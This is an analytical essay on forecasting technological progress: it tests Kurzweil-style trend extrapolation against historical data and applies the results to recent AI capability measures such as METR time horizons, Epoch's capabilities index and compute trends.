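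Several of the largest jumps came from technologies that worked on a new principle. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending messages across the ocean about 2,000 years ahead of trend. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. Other new technologies stayed close to the trend, as in particle accelerators. In telecommunications, the product of bandwidth and distance never jumped even ten years ahead of trend between 1840 and 2015, though the technology changed from telegraph wires to optical fibre.

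AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its figure of 12 out of 38 trends is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. Its results also varied with the kind of measure.

| What the trend measures | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of ships | 16 | 13 | 73 |
| A basic physical property, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 8 |
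| How well a product does its job, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 5 |

A builder with enough money can make one ship or tower far bigger than any before it, as Gustave Eiffel's company did in 1889. Making a tool many times better at its purpose in one step is harder. The third group, which is the closest to Ayres's functional capability, had few jumps, though six trends are too few for a firm conclusion.

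A successor can also change the slope without causing a large jump. The aircraft speed record rose by 16 miles an hour each year until 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set a record 19 years ahead of the trend. The record then rose by 129 miles an hour each year until 1976. The number of jumps also depends on the choice of trend line. Royal Navy warships show 11 jumps in tonnage against linear or exponential trends and none against a curve that accelerates towards infinity. A sufficiently flexible curve can therefore make a jump disappear, which is a reason to be cautious about Kurzweil's smooth fit.

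### How wide the margin of error should be

Since trends sometimes break, a forecast needs a margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies. For each technology, they estimated the trend at every possible date from only the five most recent yearly changes, then forecast every later year in the record up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

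They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks are permanent, so a bad year shifts the whole future path. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give the variance of the forecast error in its simplest form:

variance = s² (n + n²/m)

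Here s is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, n is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the n future shocks, each of which adds s² to the variance. The second comes from not knowing the true trend. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of s²/m, and projecting it n years ahead multiplies that variance by n².

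Farmer and Lafond estimated s = 0.15 for solar panels. With 20 years of past changes and a forecast 20 years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (20 + 20) = 0.9, and the standard deviation is about 0.95. Since these are logarithms, one standard deviation is a factor of exp(0.95), or about 2.6. Solar panel costs had been falling by about 10 percent a year, and at that rate they would drop 7.4-fold over 20 years. The range within one standard deviation runs from a 2.9-fold drop to a 19-fold one, and about a third of outcomes should fall outside it. With only five past changes, the factor rises to 4.5.

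The real errors were larger than this simple formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. The correction that best fitted the data raises the factor of 2.6 to about 3.6. After that correction, the errors grew with time much as the theory predicted. Trends persisted well enough to be useful. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though the researchers had less data at those horizons.

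Kurzweil (2006) was more confident, saying in an interview that he could give a figure for the cost of computing in 2010, or of reading one unit of DNA in 2012, and that it was "likely to be correct". For DNA sequencing, Farmer and Lafond estimated s at 0.83. Even with 12 past changes as data, one standard deviation of error in a six-year forecast is then a factor of about 12. Their estimate reflects an abrupt fall in cost as new sequencing machines came into use from about 2008, a break that a smooth curve drawn in 2006 would have missed.

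These error margins don't transfer directly to an envelope, because most of Farmer and Lafond's series follow a single product, such as memory chips, polyethylene or Japanese beer. An envelope might be steadier, because a successor can take over when one product stalls. It might also be less steady, because a successor can change the slope, as electronics did. The formula can compare existing rivals. For example, if a competitor costs a third as much as solar panels and its price stays flat, solar should catch up in about 11 years on average. The formula can't be applied to a technology that nobody has invented, because there is no record to estimate from.

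The data also don't establish what causes progress. Lafond and colleagues compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production for 51 products and technologies, and found them about equally accurate. Production of most of these goods had grown exponentially, so time and cumulative production rose together. If costs fall because people make more of something, then a slowdown in production would slow the decline in costs, and no one could predict that change from a chart of cost against time.

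### The objections and Kurzweil's replies

Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used in his 2005 book, objects that the whole process is itself an S-curve. He argues that anything that grows under competition eventually meets a limit, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle of the curve for an endless exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. He accepted in 2001 that matter and energy set a limit on computing, but did not expect the limit to become relevant for a couple of centuries.

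Growth so far doesn't show which of them is right, but a forecaster can easily put the ceiling too low, as Modis has done. According to Fisher and Severini, in 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 percent. Kurzweil has offered no measurement of where the ceiling lies.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the inference from computing power to intelligence. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises their 2011 article as arguing that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To develop that software, researchers would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or build an equivalent from scratch, and Allen thought none of this would happen by 2045. He and Greaves also described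 a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprinted a passage in which they wrote that understanding the brain's structure gets harder as scientists learn more.

Kurzweil answered that the brain's design must be simpler than its wiring, since the human genome, once compressed, contains only about 50 million bytes. He added that software had been improving exponentially too. Allen was right that a chart of hardware could not by itself predict intelligence, and Kurzweil had said as much in 2001. But both men overestimated the role of brain science. In 2001 Kurzweil considered scanning and copying the brain the most compelling route, and expected tiny robots in its capillaries to do the scanning by about 2030. Developers have made their largest advances by training neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data, an approach Kurzweil had also mentioned as a possibility.

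Like the early envelope charts, Kurzweil's may only record trends that happened to survive. His 49 machines were famous ones, from a field already known to have advanced. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, among them crude oil and nuclear electricity. This suited a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster at the time, without the full records they used, would not have known which to drop. The historian Henry Adams had to choose a trend without hindsight. Fisher and Severini recount that he extrapolated from the growth of coal mining, a measure few people would now choose, and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

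Kurzweil defends his law by citing many examples, including memory, communications, DNA sequencing and the internet. He argues that the law is most precise for information technologies. But he chose these examples after they had grown quickly, and not all of them kept growing. His essay charts the number of computers connected to the internet, which had been doubling every year. The Internet Systems Consortium, which ran the survey, counted about 110 million in early 2001 and about 1 billion in both 2014 and 2019. Processor clock speed was still rising by about 28 percent a year in Nordhaus's latest data but has risen little since, while calculations per dollar have continued to improve.

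Fisher and Severini argue more broadly that anyone who calls a transformation by AI inevitable has the burden of showing, with certainty, that machines can be intelligent, that history will go on working as it has, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They consider it easier to defend the claim that the transformation is likely. They also warn that belief in inevitability can help bring the transformation about, because companies and governments race to be first. They go too far in treating the dispute as one that evidence cannot settle, since Nordhaus's data count against a steadily rising growth rate. But they are right to criticize certainty, which nothing in the record of past trends justifies.

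They also cite an estimate by economists that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so that each advance takes more effort than the one before. Kurzweil replies to worries about limits that each stage of technology supplies better tools for the next, and that human ingenuity keeps finding new directions. His model, however, assumes that this feedback never weakens. Suppose instead that the rate of discovery is proportional to spending times the square root of the stock of knowledge, W, so that quadrupling W only doubles the rate. If spending still grows at rate g, then W eventually grows at the constant rate 2g. The envelope is then a straight line on a semi-log plot, as Ayres's followers usually drew it, but it stays straight only as long as budgets keep growing exponentially.

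## The argument applied to AI progress

Forecasters of AI reason much as Ayres did when they argue that progress will continue even if one way of improving the models stops producing gains. Until about 2024, most gains came from scaling up pretraining, in which developers train a neural network to predict text, using more text and computation each time. They then added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correctly solving problems such as programming tasks. Models trained this way reason at length before answering, so developers could also improve the answers by using more computation on each one. Finally, developers turned the models into agents, which use software tools to carry out a task over many steps.

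The writer Benjamin Todd predicted in March 2025 that all four sources of gains would keep working through 2028. He reviewed the prediction in October 2026 and found that so far they had (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). This version of the argument claims only that the sources will keep contributing, whether or not each has a ceiling, so it doesn't depend on S-curves.

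AI progress also differs from Ayres's picture of succession, in which a new technology replaces the old one, as the jet engine replaced the propeller. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model and improves it, so an older method can begin to deliver gains again after a newer one has arrived.

### What the curve should measure

To test the argument, a forecaster needs a measure of functional capability that keeps its meaning as methods change. A single benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, too quickly becomes too easy to measure further progress. The newsletter Understanding AI tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020. GPT-2 scored 32 percent, not much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 44 percent, GPT-4 86 percent and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90 percent. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so scores can't go much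 above 93 percent. The scores follow an S-curve because of this limit in the test, so their levelling off isn't evidence that the models have stopped improving.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who model a score as

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

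Here C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer estimates all these values together from the known scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. Harder benchmarks extend the scale as models approach the maximum score on easier ones, so the index is in effect an envelope over the S-curves of successive benchmarks.

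The index's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Linear growth in the index therefore means exponential growth in those odds, so a forecaster can extend a straight line without a semi-log plot.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it fits a logistic curve to the results for each agent, which can be written as

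P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 percent time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80 percent time horizon of h / 4^(1/b). With b at 1, this is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, and with b at 0.6 it is a tenth.

METR uses this curve only to relate success to task length. It does not fit an S-curve to the growth of time horizons over the years, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because, as Wagenvoort's simulations showed, an S-curve's ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

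The growth has been exponential but not steady. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt also noted that developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning without causing a very large jump.

Recent values are uncertain because the tasks are nearly too easy to measure the newest models. In January 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leading model. Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been much too conservative, though the 95 percent interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.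 METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Even if time horizons were measured perfectly, equal ratios of task length may not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI barely changed between tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The same doubling time thus represents faster progress above 30 minutes than below it.

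### Did one source take over from another?

Scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index show a pattern like the changeovers between technologies in the earlier calculation. In the table published with *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose only from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.6 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. By December 2024 it had reached 142.3, for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and finds that the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after that date as in the two years before. But OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a preview of o1, only in September 2024, so reinforcement learning on reasoning cannot explain the first months of the acceleration.

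The faster growth has lasted, which makes it a trend break rather than a temporary deviation from the old trend. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 14 points a year from September 2024. In November 2026 its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above that trend and five points above the previous record. The best model a year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154, so the best score rose about 20 points in the latest year.

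*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports pretraining losses, which help separate the sources. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text before any reinforcement learning, and lower is better. The table gives some of these losses beside scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, as listed in a Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

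| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |

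Losses are comparable only within a company, and the scores differ from Epoch AI's because Anthropic uses its own tests. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, so nearly all of the gain came after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss than o1 and o3 but scored lower than both. Anyone extrapolating from pretraining alone would have expected GPT-4.5 to be the strongest of the four models.

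Pretraining had looked close to exhausted. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, written in late 2024, inferred that two expected large models, OpenAI's Orion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, had performed disappointingly because neither had appeared. Anthropic's loss did stay flat from June 2024 to February 2025, and an S-curve fitted in early 2025 would have put the limit near that level. But by April 2026 the loss had fallen to 0.250, and in November an unreleased model reached 0.225.

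The renewed fall in loss has not raised capability in proportion. 机器之心 also reports a METR analysis that found OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026, without a similar acceleration in the capabilities index. Gains from other sources may have slowed, or each improvement in loss may now add less capability, but the totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

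### Why a compute trend can mislead in either direction

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an input, like the accelerator budgets that helped raise beam energy. Outsiders can estimate it even when companies disclose little else, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that it has continued to rise. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that growth in the computing power of AI chips sold had slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold.

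A forecaster who extended only this trend could underestimate AI progress, because it omits algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that yields the same capability from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to match growth in chip sales while efficiency kept improving at that rate, the product of training compute and efficiency, often called effective compute, would grow 15-fold a year instead of 36-fold. On a logarithmic scale, growth in training compute would fall by almost half, but growth in effective compute would fall by only about a quarter.

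Kaplan says algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of their training compute were typically too high, so outsiders were extrapolating from inaccurate charts.

Multiplying the two growth rates can also overestimate progress, because the rates depend on each other. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ training operations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. It was an estimated 91 times as efficient at the training scale researchers used when they introduced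 it in 2017. If compute grew more slowly, gains of this kind would slow too, and the 15-fold figure would be too high.

Experiments with small models give a much lower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold one. The combined gain was about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The tests excluded reinforcement learning and may have missed improvements that appear only at scale, so they don't refute Ho and colleagues' estimate, but they suggest that a sixfold rate may not hold for every method and scale.

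The importance of data supports one of the main warnings about scaling, that developers are running out of fresh, good-quality data. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the 2026 findings of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The panel credits larger training runs with the main advances since 2021, but it warns of this data shortage and says the computation behind leading models has become too expensive. It thinks further gains will come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

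The AI100 panel therefore disputes the growth of inputs but accepts that new sources of gains will arrive, so its own forecast is close to an envelope argument. Kaplan's figures support the emphasis on algorithms, though they also show pretraining improving through 2026 despite the shortage of data. The cost of compute may matter even if individual training runs stay small. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

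### The dispute over the slope

The futurist and author Ramez Naam disputes the measure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He converted models' capability scores into METR time horizons and compared these with how the same companies' models perform on real work. At 80 percent success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports and 41 times as long as Google's. Another comparison, using the best model of September 2026, gave a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

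METR had already given an explanation for much of this gap. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results, while real work depends on colleagues and unwritten knowledge and has goals that are hard to score. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also considered its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours, and the 26.7-hour figure exceeds that limit.

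A constant gap would leave the slope unchanged. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the horizon on real work would reach any given length about 20 months after the benchmark horizon did. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

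Some of OpenAI's data suggest a faster slope. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Under the logistic formula above, with b at 1, that implies a 2.9-fold increase in the horizon over seven months, or a doubling every four and a half months. With b at 0.6, the doubling time is under three months. Both estimates assume that b stayed constant and that staff gave the agents similar work throughout. If staff handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, the true growth was faster. A few months of data from one company can't settle the question, but they are evidence about the relevant kind of work.

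The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts the usual measures and argues that the slope has become steeper because AI now speeds up AI research, much as Kurzweil's feedback argument would predict. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, close to 2^0.8.

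Under their own model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4 percent chance. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. One of their simpler methods extends the recent rate of progress without further acceleration, and it still predicts such a system by the end of 2027.

Outsiders can't check the estimate this rests on. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. One public graph can also be read less dramatically. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum commenter dprkay found that it fits a one-off jump with Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic first released as a preview in April 2026, followed by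 growth 1.63 times as steep as before. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute might have brought future gains forward. A jump of that kind would not repeat every year.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model, each unit of improvement leads to another f units. If f is below 1, the total is 1 + f + f² + …, or 1/(1 − f). If f is 1 or more, the loop sustains itself. Naam's estimate corresponds to an f between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback would add only 11 to 25 percent to progress from other causes. METR's later assessment suggests a stronger effect, but even a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

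Models also have not shown that they can take over all of the research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that progress on some capabilities remained exponential, but that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which it cannot do for the choice of a research direction.

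People who expected fast progress have still been more accurate recently. Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected an 80 percent METR horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. Todd expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, and they reached 94 percent by September.

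Todd did not dispute the arrival of new sources of gains, but got the slope wrong because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. The logistic formula implies that, at low scores, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step in capability as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

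Todd's results come from a single period, and many forecasters made the same mistake about the same acceleration, so their errors are closer to one surprise than to dozens of independent ones. Forecasts of the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most others expected little effect on output or employment by this date, and so far there has been little.
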